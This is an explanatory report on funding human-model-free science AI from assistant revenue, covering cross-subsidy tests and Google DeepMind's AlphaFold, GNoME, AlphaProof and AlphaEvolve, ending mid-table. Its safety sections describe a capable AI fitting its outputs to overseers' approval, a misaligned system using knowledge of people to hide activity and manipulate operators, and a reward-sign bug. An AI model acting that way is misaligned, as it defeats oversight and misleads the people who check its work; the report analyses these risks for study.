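# Paying for restricted science AI with revenue from a general assistant inside one developer

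## What is a restricted science system, and why would an assistant pay for it?

A restricted science system is an AI system that a developer builds for a scientific or engineering domain, such as protein chemistry or materials, while trying to keep it from learning about people. It differs from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which a company trains largely on human text and sells for work with and for people. Some safety researchers think powerful AI would be less dangerous if it knew a lot of physics and no psychology. Such systems may not earn enough to cover their costs, and one suggestion is that a company with a profitable assistant should fund them. In this report, a hybrid developer is a company that builds both.

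A developer can use revenue from an assistant to pay for a science laboratory. The difficulty is that the cheapest way to build a science system alongside an assistant is to reuse what went into the assistant, including knowledge of people.

### The case for leaving people out

A human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict or influence what people think, want or do. It need not be a separate component, and a system trained on human writing acquires one even if nobody intended it to. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) cites "Thoughts on Human Models", a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, for the case against human models.

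Kumar and Garrabrant observe that human values are hard to write down, so researchers in their field, AI safety, usually have the machine learn them from what people say, do or approve of. The machine then learns how people judge outcomes. This is a stand-in for what people would want on reflection, and the two can differ.

Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI to design the mass transit of a new city. They test it in a sandbox on made-up data, then on stranger data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics. If the system knows only about transit, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good, because the system wasn't working on how it looked. If the system also has an accurate model of the engineers, it may have fitted the design to their approval, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. The engineers' judgement is the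 only check they have, and it is then no longer independent of the system. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject: the higher the mark, the less the teacher can learn from it. They admit that a weaker form of the problem remains without any human model, because engineers who reject odd designs and debug the system until the oddities stop are also selecting, more slowly, for designs that get past them.

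Another reason to restrict a system is the risk of bugs. If a programming error turns a bounded task into the unlimited pursuit of some goal, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the goal were puzzle solving than anything to do with human wants, because the very worst outcomes depend on information about what people care about. Their simple example is a flipped sign. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in 2019 while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2. A code change reversed both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural, so the output stayed fluent. The instructions had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else while the staff slept. A model that had learned only crystal structures could not have failed in this way.

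The same knowledge would help a system that had come to work against its operators, since a good psychological model makes it easier to hide its activity, find gaps in their security and manipulate them. It also gives outsiders a target, because they can threaten the values that a system faithfully serves. Kumar and Garrabrant also speculate that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts goal-directed beings may develop goal-directed parts. They think that predicting such beings raises this last risk only slightly.

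They acknowledge that people are hard to leave out. Somebody has to turn a useful aim into a specification that makes no reference to human wishes, which is difficult for something like a transit system that exists to serve passengers. Even an abstract puzzle reflects the person who set it. They advise deciding early whether to build a model of humans, because one is worth having only if it is very good. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human text and video, which is how a hybrid developer trains its main product.

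### Oversight and usefulness

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, did not dispute the reasoning but rejected the programme in 2019 because of its effect on usefulness. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the space of possible AI behaviours, so the most useful system will be the one that obtains the most bits and interprets them correctly. But a system with that many bits understands people very well. A developer who withholds them limits what the system can do, and somebody else will build one without that limit. On his view, research on avoiding human models therefore matters only in futures where developers can do without the most useful systems. That might happen through strong global coordination, which he set aside, or because one developer gets so far ahead that it can decline to build them and stop others from doing so, which he thought particularly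 unlikely.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation in which Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, took up the argument with Shah. By then the dispute centred on oversight. People can make an AI system safer by watching how it reasons and correcting it, but a system supervised this way learns about its supervisors. Keeping knowledge of people out of the system therefore means giving up some of the supervision.

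Shah first claimed that how much a system models people depends on its task and hardly at all on the source of its feedback, so a physics system with human trainers would still know little about humans. Garrabrant answered that overseeing a system requires more of a person than physics does, and that the extra ends up in the system. Shah conceded that feedback on results can be almost free of human content but feedback on the process of reasoning probably cannot. He guessed, using numbers he said he was making up, that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold but add only one per cent in a sales or marketing system. The contrast still suggests that a science system could learn more about people from its supervision than from its subject matter.

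Garrabrant's reasons for giving it up had changed since 2019 and now depended on what an inspector could hope to detect. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to tell a superhuman system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. He saw no hope of telling honest help from manipulation inside a system that models humans as part of its job. He therefore thought the system should be barred from modeling people at all, a rule somebody might be able to enforce. He conceded that a system given no guidance on how to reason has to discover reasoning through something like evolution, and may end up working in an alien way that nobody understands. He did not claim to know which danger was greater. Neither option satisfied him and he wanted work on both, but far fewer people were working on his.

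Garrabrant gave a moderate probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align (to make them reliably do what people intend). He gave a small but not negligible probability to the claim that such systems could be enough to get the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Shah thought it almost certain that some superhuman science is possible without human models, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. But he would have bet against general scientific reasoning being developed without them, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier. Later general assistants did learn it from human text, which supports Shah's view of what is easier but doesn't settle whether systems without human models are safer, as Garrabrant argued.

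Shah also worried about how the risk changes as systems become more capable. He thought a restricted system was the safer choice while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but much the more frightening one if it was far smarter, because a system that seeks resources has a reason to learn about the humans who hold them. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on such systems forever. Their views were close on one practical matter. Shah thought it was worth pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever the technical research found, which is largely a decision about what companies build and sell.

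### STEM AI and its customers

Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, had already turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI. A developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure that the model reasons about nothing outside this sandbox. Hubinger doubted that the sandbox would be enough. The best possible solver of science problems would probably still have goals that conflict with people's, so safety depends on the inspection, which should be easier because the model doesn't represent humans. A model that reasons only about its sandbox might also create another model that reasons about things outside it.

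Hubinger also assessed each of his eleven proposals on two kinds of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. For STEM AI, this depends on how hard science problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, a question he left open in 2020. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would fill the economic niches for which people want advanced AI. He considered this one of the proposal's biggest problems, since confining the system to science could massively limit its applications. But he also thought that protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, as well as cures for major illnesses. He noted that STEM AI cannot help align the next AI, because that work is about people. The world might therefore get powerful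 new technology sooner without being better prepared for it.

Those prizes benefit society, but a developer needs revenue to cover its costs. Most of what customers pay an AI company for is work with people or on their behalf, such as answering complaints, drafting contracts, tutoring, selling, and writing software from incomplete instructions. A system without a human model is bad at nearly all of it. Its natural buyers are laboratories, drug companies and manufacturers, who are far fewer and may wait years before a predicted molecule earns anything. Much of the benefit then goes to patients and the drug's maker rather than to the developer. Hubinger could be right about the economic boon and the developer could still go broke. He offers no estimate of demand for either science systems or assistants. Revenue from an assistant would have to cover any shortfall.

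### Restricted knowledge and restricted access

A restricted science system, in the sense of Kumar, Garrabrant and Hubinger, has limits on its knowledge and abilities, though anybody might be allowed to use it. In AI, "restricted" also commonly refers to limits on who can use a model. Companies sometimes sell a powerful model only to vetted customers, usually because it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers.

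Restricting who can use a model doesn't restrict what it knows about people, or vice versa. A protein-structure predictor could be open to every laboratory and contain nothing about human psychology. A model for vetted biologists may still know a great deal about people, and this may be true of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model with controlled access. Vetting customers also doesn't solve the transit engineers' problem. A trustworthy customer who reads a persuasive but bad design is as exposed as anyone else, because the problem comes from what the model has learned about its readers.

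### Who is subsidising whom?

Saying that an assistant "pays for" a science system could mean several things, which economists can separate using a test Gerald Faulhaber published in 1975. He had in mind public enterprises such as the post and the telephone. When a monopoly sells many services over one network, some of its costs belong to no single service, so it is hard to tell whether revenue from letters is paying for parcels.

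The test for a cross-subsidy uses two measures of cost. A product's *stand-alone cost* is what it would cost a company that made nothing else. Its *incremental cost* is how much a company's total cost rises when it adds the product to what it already makes. *Funding Universal Services* (Haller, Jaag and Trinkner, 2019) states that a service receives no cross-subsidy if its revenue at least covers its incremental cost. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, from the country's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses stand-alone cost to determine whether a service is the source of a cross-subsidy and incremental cost to determine whether it is the recipient.

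An invented example makes this concrete. An assistant alone costs 100. A science system alone costs 12. One company making both spends 106. The science system's incremental cost is then

106 − 100 = 6.

If the science system earns 4, it falls 2 short and receives a subsidy of 2. If it earns 8, it receives no subsidy, even though 8 is less than the 12 it would cost a specialist firm. Both the science system and the assistant still gain from the arrangement. A company that has to break even then needs 98 from the assistant's customers, instead of the 100 it would need if it made only the assistant. So the assistant may not have to pay for science at all.

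When the science system earns only 4, the assistant's customers have to bring in 102, which is 2 more than the assistant's stand-alone cost. The match is no accident. Write R for revenue and C for cost, with A for the assistant and S for the science system. If the company breaks even, then

R(A) + R(S) = C(A and S).

Subtract the condition that the assistant's customers pay no more than its stand-alone cost, R(A) ≤ C(A), and what remains is

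R(S) ≥ C(A and S) − C(A),

which is the incremental-cost test. *Approaches To Public Utility Pricing*, a text on Indian postal charges, derives the same result for any number of services and draws a consequence that bears on how long a subsidy can last. Customers who pay more than the stand-alone cost of their service have a reason to leave, and a rival that offers only that service can profitably take them. An assistant priced to bring in 102 is open to a competitor that makes nothing but an assistant and needs only 100.

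The break-even assumption matters because AI companies often lose money. Suppose that the science system earns 4 and the assistant 90, leaving the company 12 short of its total cost of 106. The science system has not covered its incremental cost, but neither has the assistant, whose incremental cost is 94 (the total cost minus the science system's stand-alone cost of 12). The assistant's customers can therefore hardly be paying for the science. Shareholders, or another business with the same owner, are paying for it. The European Commission's 2001 decision on Deutsche Post, as quoted by Haller and colleagues, allows for such cases. Under its version of Faulhaber's rule, a cross-subsidy exists only where one service earns less than its incremental cost and another earns more than its stand-alone cost. Although regulators have worked with these ideas for decades, Faulhaber (2005) found in *Cross-Subsidy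 Analysis with More Than Two Services* that people had often misunderstood and misapplied both tests.

### Where the saving comes from

In the example, the company spends 106 to make the two products together instead of 112 (100 plus 12) to make them separately, a saving of 6. Economists call such a saving *economies of scope*. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) traces the idea to John Panzar and Robert Willig, who showed in 1981 that economies of scope imply shared inputs, such as a machine that can make several products, a management team that runs several lines, or knowledge of one product that lowers the cost of another.

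The developer gets the saving by sharing between the two products, but sharing may also carry a human model from the assistant into the restricted science system. If the developer keeps the products wholly apart, it loses the saving, and the science system's incremental cost goes back up to 12.

| | Built with shared inputs | Built separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of both products | 106 | 112 |
| Incremental cost of the science system | 6 | 12 |
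| Subsidy if it earns 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Subsidy if it earns 8 | none | 4 |

A science system that earns 8 covers its costs in one column and needs support in the other, even though its customers and sales are the same in both. So the more strictly a developer separates the science system from the assistant, the more it depends on the assistant's profits or on its owners' willingness to accept losses.

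An invented example cannot show how large such savings are in AI, and other industries give only a rough idea. Koh and Raval used surveys of large American manufacturers from the 1970s, which recorded how much capital and how much management and marketing expense firms could not trace to any one line of business. Two-thirds of the firms reported shared inputs of both sorts. When Koh and Raval simulated halving shared inputs, the average firm lost only 3.4 per cent of its revenue. The loss was 2.3 per cent in firms with two or three lines of business and 4 per cent in those with ten or more. The savings in AI could be much bigger, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes at almost no cost, whereas a factory line can serve only so many products at once. Bigger savings would also make sharing more tempting.

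Passing Faulhaber's incremental-cost test does not prove that sharing saves money, either. Baseman (1981), in *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, gives a counterexample. Two services cost 40 each when separate firms provide them, or 80 in total. A single firm providing both spends 50 on a common input and 20 on each service, or 90 in total. Dropping one service would save it only 20, so it can sell that service for between 20 and 40, pass the test, and undercut every specialist. It recovers the rest from captive customers of the other service, who pay more than 50 for something a separate firm could provide for 40.

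Baseman was writing about telephone monopolies, whose subscribers were less free to leave than an assistant's customers are, but the accounting point still applies. If a science system is a thin layer on top of a huge general model, its incremental cost will almost automatically be small, because the company books the expensive general model as a cost common to all its products. A low incremental cost may show only how much the science system relies on the assistant's model.

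### What the two products can share

Cash is the simplest thing to hand over, and it carries no information about people, but a developer that gives its science team only money still pays the full 12. The developer can also share computers, since the same data centre can train an assistant one week and a materials model the next. The processors retain nothing from the earlier job unless somebody stores it. Shared staff bring methods and habits from one project to the other, and they may be the people whose supervision worried Garrabrant. Shared data can put human writing directly into a science system's training. Sharing weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, passes on the most information about people, because the science system starts with whatever the assistant has learned about them. It probably also saves the most money, because the developer has already paid for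 the training.

Google DeepMind is a natural case to study because it makes both Gemini, one of the leading general assistants, and a line of science systems that includes AlphaFold, GNoME for new crystals and AlphaEvolve for algorithms. Google formed the laboratory in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own Google Brain team. The parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so it is unclear whether revenue from Gemini funds any of the science. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also offer assistants, but their sources of money and records in science differ.

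## Which of Google DeepMind's science systems work without a model of people?

AlphaFold and GNoME work without a model of people. AlphaEvolve uses one, Gemini, to generate its proposals. AlphaProof, which proves theorems, falls in between because it has its own weights but learned from human-written text and from problems that Gemini had translated.

Scientific papers usually list what went into a system but much more rarely report what it learned. For AlphaFold and GNoME, the list is nearly enough, because a network trained only on data about atoms and amino acids has had no material from which to learn psychology. Prose and code contain some such material, so finding out what a network learned from them would require inspecting its internals. Hubinger's STEM AI depends on that inspection. A system can also gain knowledge of people from another model, if developers start from an assistant's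 weights or call on an assistant while the system runs.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

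AlphaFold's main input is the protein's sequence, written with one letter for each amino acid. Search tools collect similar sequences from other organisms and line them up, because two positions that tend to change together across these sequences are often in contact in the folded protein. If laboratories have already solved the structure of a related protein, AlphaFold can use that too. The first part of the network, a stack of 48 blocks, maintains one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly updates each from the other. Some of these updates encourage consistent geometry, since the distances among any three positions have to fit a triangle. The second part converts the tables into a location and an orientation for each amino acid. The network outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen and a score for how reliable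 each part of the prediction is.

DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures released up to April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It then used a first version to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences, and trained a final model from scratch on three parts predictions to one part experimental structures. The team also borrowed an exercise from language models, training the network to fill in hidden letters, but the letters stood for amino acids and none of the training data was human prose.

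In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind competition that used unpublished protein structures. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The data slightly reflect human choices, since the archive holds the structures that laboratories chose to study and managed to solve. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as producing the structure most likely to appear there. For instance, where a protein normally holds a zinc ion, AlphaFold can arrange the surrounding atoms correctly although it doesn't predict the ion itself. Such regularities partly reflect laboratory practice, but nobody could use them to work out what a crystallographer wants. AlphaFold also covers the proteins of the human body, but this knowledge of human biology has no bearing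 on what anyone thinks.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to complexes in which proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions or small molecules such as drugs. The user supplies the sequences, any chemical modifications, and the small molecules in a standard line notation. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion to predict the structure. During training, the developers add random noise to the positions of atoms and the network learns to remove it, so the trained network can produce a structure from pure noise.

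Diffusion initially led AlphaFold 3 to invent plausible structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, a fault AlphaFold 2 did not have. The developers largely fixed this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They added structures predicted by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which draws shapeless stretches as long loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. AlphaFold-Multimer was trained only on proteins, so its predictions contained no information about people. AlphaFold 3's remaining faults are physical. It gave molecules the wrong handedness in 4.4 per cent of cases on one benchmark, it sometimes places atoms on top of each other, and it predicts static structures for molecules that move.

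Experiments reveal all of these faults, and AlphaFold contains no information about the people who run the experiments. Looking convincing does not improve a prediction's score in CASP. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit engineers would have wanted a check like this, which the system could not anticipate.

However, DeepMind left people out of AlphaFold because it needed molecular data to make accurate predictions about molecules, not as a safety measure. Nothing in the design would have kept text out if adding it had improved the predictions. AlphaFold also answers only one kind of question, so it doesn't resolve Shah's doubt about general scientific reasoning.

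### GNoME

GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) looks for new inorganic crystals. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) treated a crystal as a graph, with atoms as nodes and neighbouring atoms linked, and trained networks to predict its total energy. Energy matters because a crystal tends to break up into other compounds if doing so lowers its energy. Chemists call a crystal stable if no combination of competing crystals with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The stable crystals together form a boundary called the convex hull.

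The search ran in a loop. In one version, a program generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, producing more than a billion over the whole project. GNoME estimated their energies and discarded the unpromising ones. A slower method, density functional theory (DFT), then calculated the energies of the rest using an approximation to quantum mechanics. These calculations tested GNoME's estimates and became training data for the next round. A second version started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each formula GNoME selected.

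The first networks learned from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, a public database. At the start, fewer than 6 per cent of GNoME's proposed structures were stable, and fewer than 3 per cent in the version that used only formulas. After six rounds, the figures were above 80 per cent and 33 per cent. The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known materials. Many of these displaced each other, leaving 381,000 on the updated hull. They also displaced some of the 48,000 stable crystals already known, which brought the total to 421,000. Merchant and colleagues also found that experimenters had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

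GNoME doesn't use human text. It takes element symbols and atomic positions as input and predicts energies, which are checked against a physics calculation. It is as free of any model of people as AlphaFold, though how much it discovered is a separate question.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the results as experimental chemists and reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Their main objection is that some predicted compounds place nearly interchangeable atoms in separate, orderly positions. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, does this with terbium and samarium. The two have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random over the same sites, making the compound a variant of a structure that chemists already know. DFT calculations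 miss this because they describe matter at absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours mixing at the temperatures where chemists make compounds. As a result, many different orderly arrangements of the same few elements can be counted as separate discoveries.

Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this throughout the database. Imposing order on interchangeable atoms lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's 384,870 published entries all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about 34 per cent of the total. In the main database of known inorganic crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 per cent. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten GNoME entries at random and traced every one to a known structure. GNoME's database includes 18,138 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium,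 radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and a further 23,529 that contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11 per cent of its entries. Some entries look chemically absurd, such as TbSmF₃₀, which has so much fluorine that part of it sits in the crystal as separate fluorine molecules.

According to Silicon Republic, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper. Aykol (2024), a slide presentation by one of GNoME's developers, cites work by Miura and colleagues, who used GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide experiments and made new chlorides containing four elements. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a news article reposted on an investors' forum about two years after GNoME's release, reported calls for the GNoME paper's retraction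 because many of its crystals were duplicates.

The sample of ten entries is small but informative. If fewer than about 74 per cent of all entries had a known counterpart, ten out of ten would turn up less than once in twenty draws. A compound with a known structure can still be new. Cheetham and Seshadri count a new composition in a familiar structure as a discovery, and they called one of the ten impressive for this reason. The 736 experimental matches show that GNoME can find real crystals, but they are weak evidence about the rest, since chemists had picked those compounds because they expected to be able to make them. The safest reading is that the 381,000 are structures that pass a calculation at absolute zero, and that an unknown and perhaps small share of them would be new materials.

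The dispute also bears on the case for building science systems without a model of people. GNoME's search produced many structures that fall into a blind spot in its automatic check, so a system can exploit a bad test without such a model. But nothing in the process had adjusted those structures to look right to crystallographers, and two chemists could see that something was wrong by reading a few hundred entries. If GNoME had also learned what chemists find plausible, it might have proposed the errors that are hardest to spot.

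As a remedy, Cheetham and Seshadri propose building in more chemistry, such as the fact that the rare-earth elements behave very much alike. A programmer can write that down as a rule without mentioning people. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, likewise argue that AI has to be combined with deep chemical insight before its predictions become real materials. Much of that insight is in papers, and a language model that has read them is a convenient source, but using one also brings in whatever else it has learned from human writing. The next stage of the work had already drawn on past results. 404 Media reported that an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose researchers worked with Google DeepMind, used historical data from the literature to plan its experiments.

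GNoME searched for stable crystals, and physics defines stability. Usefulness is harder to build into such a system because it depends on what people need. So far, chemists and engineers have had to decide for themselves which crystals are worth making.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program can check every step of a mathematical proof. Mathematicians build Lean proofs step by step with commands called tactics. AlphaProof combines a search over possible proofs with a network trained to propose tactics and estimate how many steps remain (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

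The 3 billion weights in AlphaProof's network do not come from Gemini, but their training began with human writing. DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of public code and mathematical text, going over the collection roughly 50 times, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. After that, AlphaProof began reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

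DeepMind began with text that people had written even for mathematics, a subject far from psychology. Hubert and colleagues call that text an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller supply of formal mathematics. This is close to Shah's argument that it is easier to learn reasoning from humans than without them.

Gemini mainly supplied the prover with problems. Unlike a chess program, which always starts from the same position, a prover needs millions of different statements to work on, and people had written very few in Lean. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. The model produced some 80 million formal statements from about 1 million problems, because each problem could yield many versions. Experts had translated only about 2,500 by hand to start the process.

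Gemini often mistranslated problems into Lean. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its first attempt was right on 60 per cent of a test set of Olympiad problems. These errors did limited harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean checked the attempted proofs, so Gemini could affect which problems AlphaProof practised on but not what counted as a proof.

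Gemini also helps when AlphaProof cannot solve a problem by search alone. The researchers used Gemini and other programs to produce hundreds of thousands of variants of each such problem, including simpler cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trained on these before returning to the original. At the 2024 Olympiad, some problems required contestants to find an answer and then prove it. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and proved the right ones in two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth problem, bringing the score of DeepMind's entry to 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal.

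AlphaProof's training data is less restricted than its output. Public code is full of comments addressed to other programmers, and mathematicians try to anticipate where readers will get lost. A network that learns to continue such text may pick up something about how people think, though surely far less than Gemini does. AlphaProof also has very little opportunity to use what it picks up, because it outputs proof tactics and Lean rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they are. A laboratory that wanted a stricter version could screen the code and text for passages about people, but it would still need something to translate the problems into Lean, and a language model is the obvious candidate for 80 million statements.

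### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. It keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter the better ones, and retains the alterations that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a large collection of mathematical problems, divides the system into a generator (the language model) and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications.

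The method taught in school takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. To look for something better, write the sixteen entries of the first matrix as a₁ to a₁₆, those of the second as b₁ to b₁₆, and those of the answer as c₁ to c₁₆. A method with R multiplications forms R products,

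mᵣ = (Σᵢ uᵣᵢ aᵢ) × (Σⱼ vᵣⱼ bⱼ), for r = 1, …, R,

and combines them into the answer,

cₖ = Σᵣ wᵣₖ mᵣ.

The coefficients u, v and w are fixed in advance, so multiplying by them doesn't count toward R. The task is to find coefficients that give the correct answer for every pair of matrices, with R as small as possible. For R = 48, there are 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 coefficients.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary program that searches for coefficients by making small corrections to random guesses. They had AlphaEvolve rewrite this program instead of asking Gemini for the coefficients.

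1. The *program database*, which stores earlier programs with their scores, supplies one program to improve and several others as inspiration.
2. The *prompt sampler* puts these into a written request, with their scores, instructions and any background that the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, giving the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. In the version of May 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
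4. The *evaluator* runs the edited program on several sizes of matrix, starting from many random guesses. It records the lowest R that the program reached and how often it got there. It also rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so that a method that is only approximately right doesn't pass.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the next round begins.

In one example from the matrix work, AlphaEvolve reached the improved program after 15 successive edits. Among other things, the edits added random noise to help the search escape poor solutions, and a penalty that pulled the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. AlphaEvolve's programs found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. Like Strassen's, the new method also works block by block on larger matrices.

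DeepMind had worked on the same problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, a specialised system that used reinforcement learning. AlphaTensor got down to 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic limited to 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve was not built for matrices, yet it improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. This is some evidence that the general engine is stronger, though the two systems are three years apart and differ in almost every other respect.

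The 48-multiplication method itself contains nothing about people. It is a list of 2,304 numbers that anyone can check by algebra, and its validity doesn't depend on Gemini. Some of AlphaEvolve's other products are nearly as transparent. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres is a few lines of arithmetic, and Google preferred it to a reinforcement learning approach partly because engineers could read and debug it.

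AlphaEvolve produced these things with a general assistant, Gemini, and uses that assistant's model of people. An example prompt in Novikov and colleagues' paper begins by telling Gemini to "act as an expert software developer", which works only if Gemini has learned something about how such a person writes. Users also describe their problem in plain language. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, explains that this description helps the model understand what the user intends. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model grade desirable qualities that are hard to calculate, such as a program's simplicity, as a substitute for human taste.

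The evaluator limits what Gemini can do with this knowledge, because a bad matrix method fails however well Gemini describes it. But this protection depends on the quality of the test, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The protection is also weaker where people give the final approval. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the low-level code that runs a transformer, a common type of neural network, automatic tests compared the new version with the old on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was right for every input. Those experts were judging the work of a system trained on a great deal of writing about how programmers judge code. Nothing suggests that Gemini misled them, but Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep this kind of check independent.

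### How much does AlphaEvolve need a large assistant?

Novikov and colleagues carried out ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes. On the matrix problem they tested five reduced versions:

- one that kept giving Gemini the original program, so that nothing evolved;
- one whose prompts contained no background on the problem;
- one without the feature that lets the language model improve its own instructions;
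- one that could change only a single function of the program;
- one that used a single small language model in place of the mixture of small and large ones.

The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the results over matrix sizes. Every reduced version did clearly worse than the full system, including the one with the small model. They showed the results as curves and did not state how large the gaps were. A second problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The only reduced versions they tested on it were the one without evolution and the one without background, so the evidence about model size comes from one kind of task.

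These results show that a more capable language model helps, but not that knowledge of people does. The small model was also a language model, and it differed from the large one in general ability as well as in whatever it knew about people. Testing whether knowledge of people helps would require comparing models that are equally good at programming, one of which had learned from far less material about people.

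FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at DeepMind, used fairly small language models trained only on code, and larger ones brought no benefit. But it could evolve only one short function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of suggestions from the model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve solved problems that FunSearch could not. They changed the rest of the system along with the model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to a general assistant. Such a system doesn't have to use Gemini. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that its developers tested with freely downloadable language models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

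AlphaEvolve has also sped up part of Gemini's training, and Novikov and colleagues suggest distilling AlphaEvolve's results into the next generation of language models. A better Gemini would then make AlphaEvolve better. This loop is attractive to a company that sells Gemini, but it ties the science system more closely to the product that a restricted system is supposed to be separate from.

### Three famous systems of two kinds

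AlphaFold and GNoME are restricted science systems, although Google DeepMind did not set out to build them without a model of people. AlphaEvolve, often grouped with them as an example of DeepMind's science work, is a general assistant applied to problems whose answers a computer can check.

The difference affects the economics as well as the safety. AlphaFold and GNoME take no weights from Gemini, so DeepMind had to pay for their training separately, and an assistant could make them cheaper only through shared resources such as computers and staff. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which Google had already paid to train, so its additional cost can be low. This is the largest saving a hybrid developer can offer, and the only one of the three systems that gets it is also the only one that contains a model of people.

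| System | Training data | Relation to Gemini | Does the restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures and sequences; its own predictions | None; it came before Gemini | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Structures of proteins and other molecules; predictions from earlier AlphaFold models | None in its training data or design | Yes |
| GNoME | Known crystals; energies from quantum-chemistry calculations | None in its training data or design | Yes, though many of its discoveries are in dispute |
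| AlphaProof | Public code and mathematical text; human proofs in Lean; its own proofs of problems that Gemini translated | Separate weights; Gemini supplies problems, variants and candidate answers | Partly: it has read human text, but it produces only proof steps that Lean checks |
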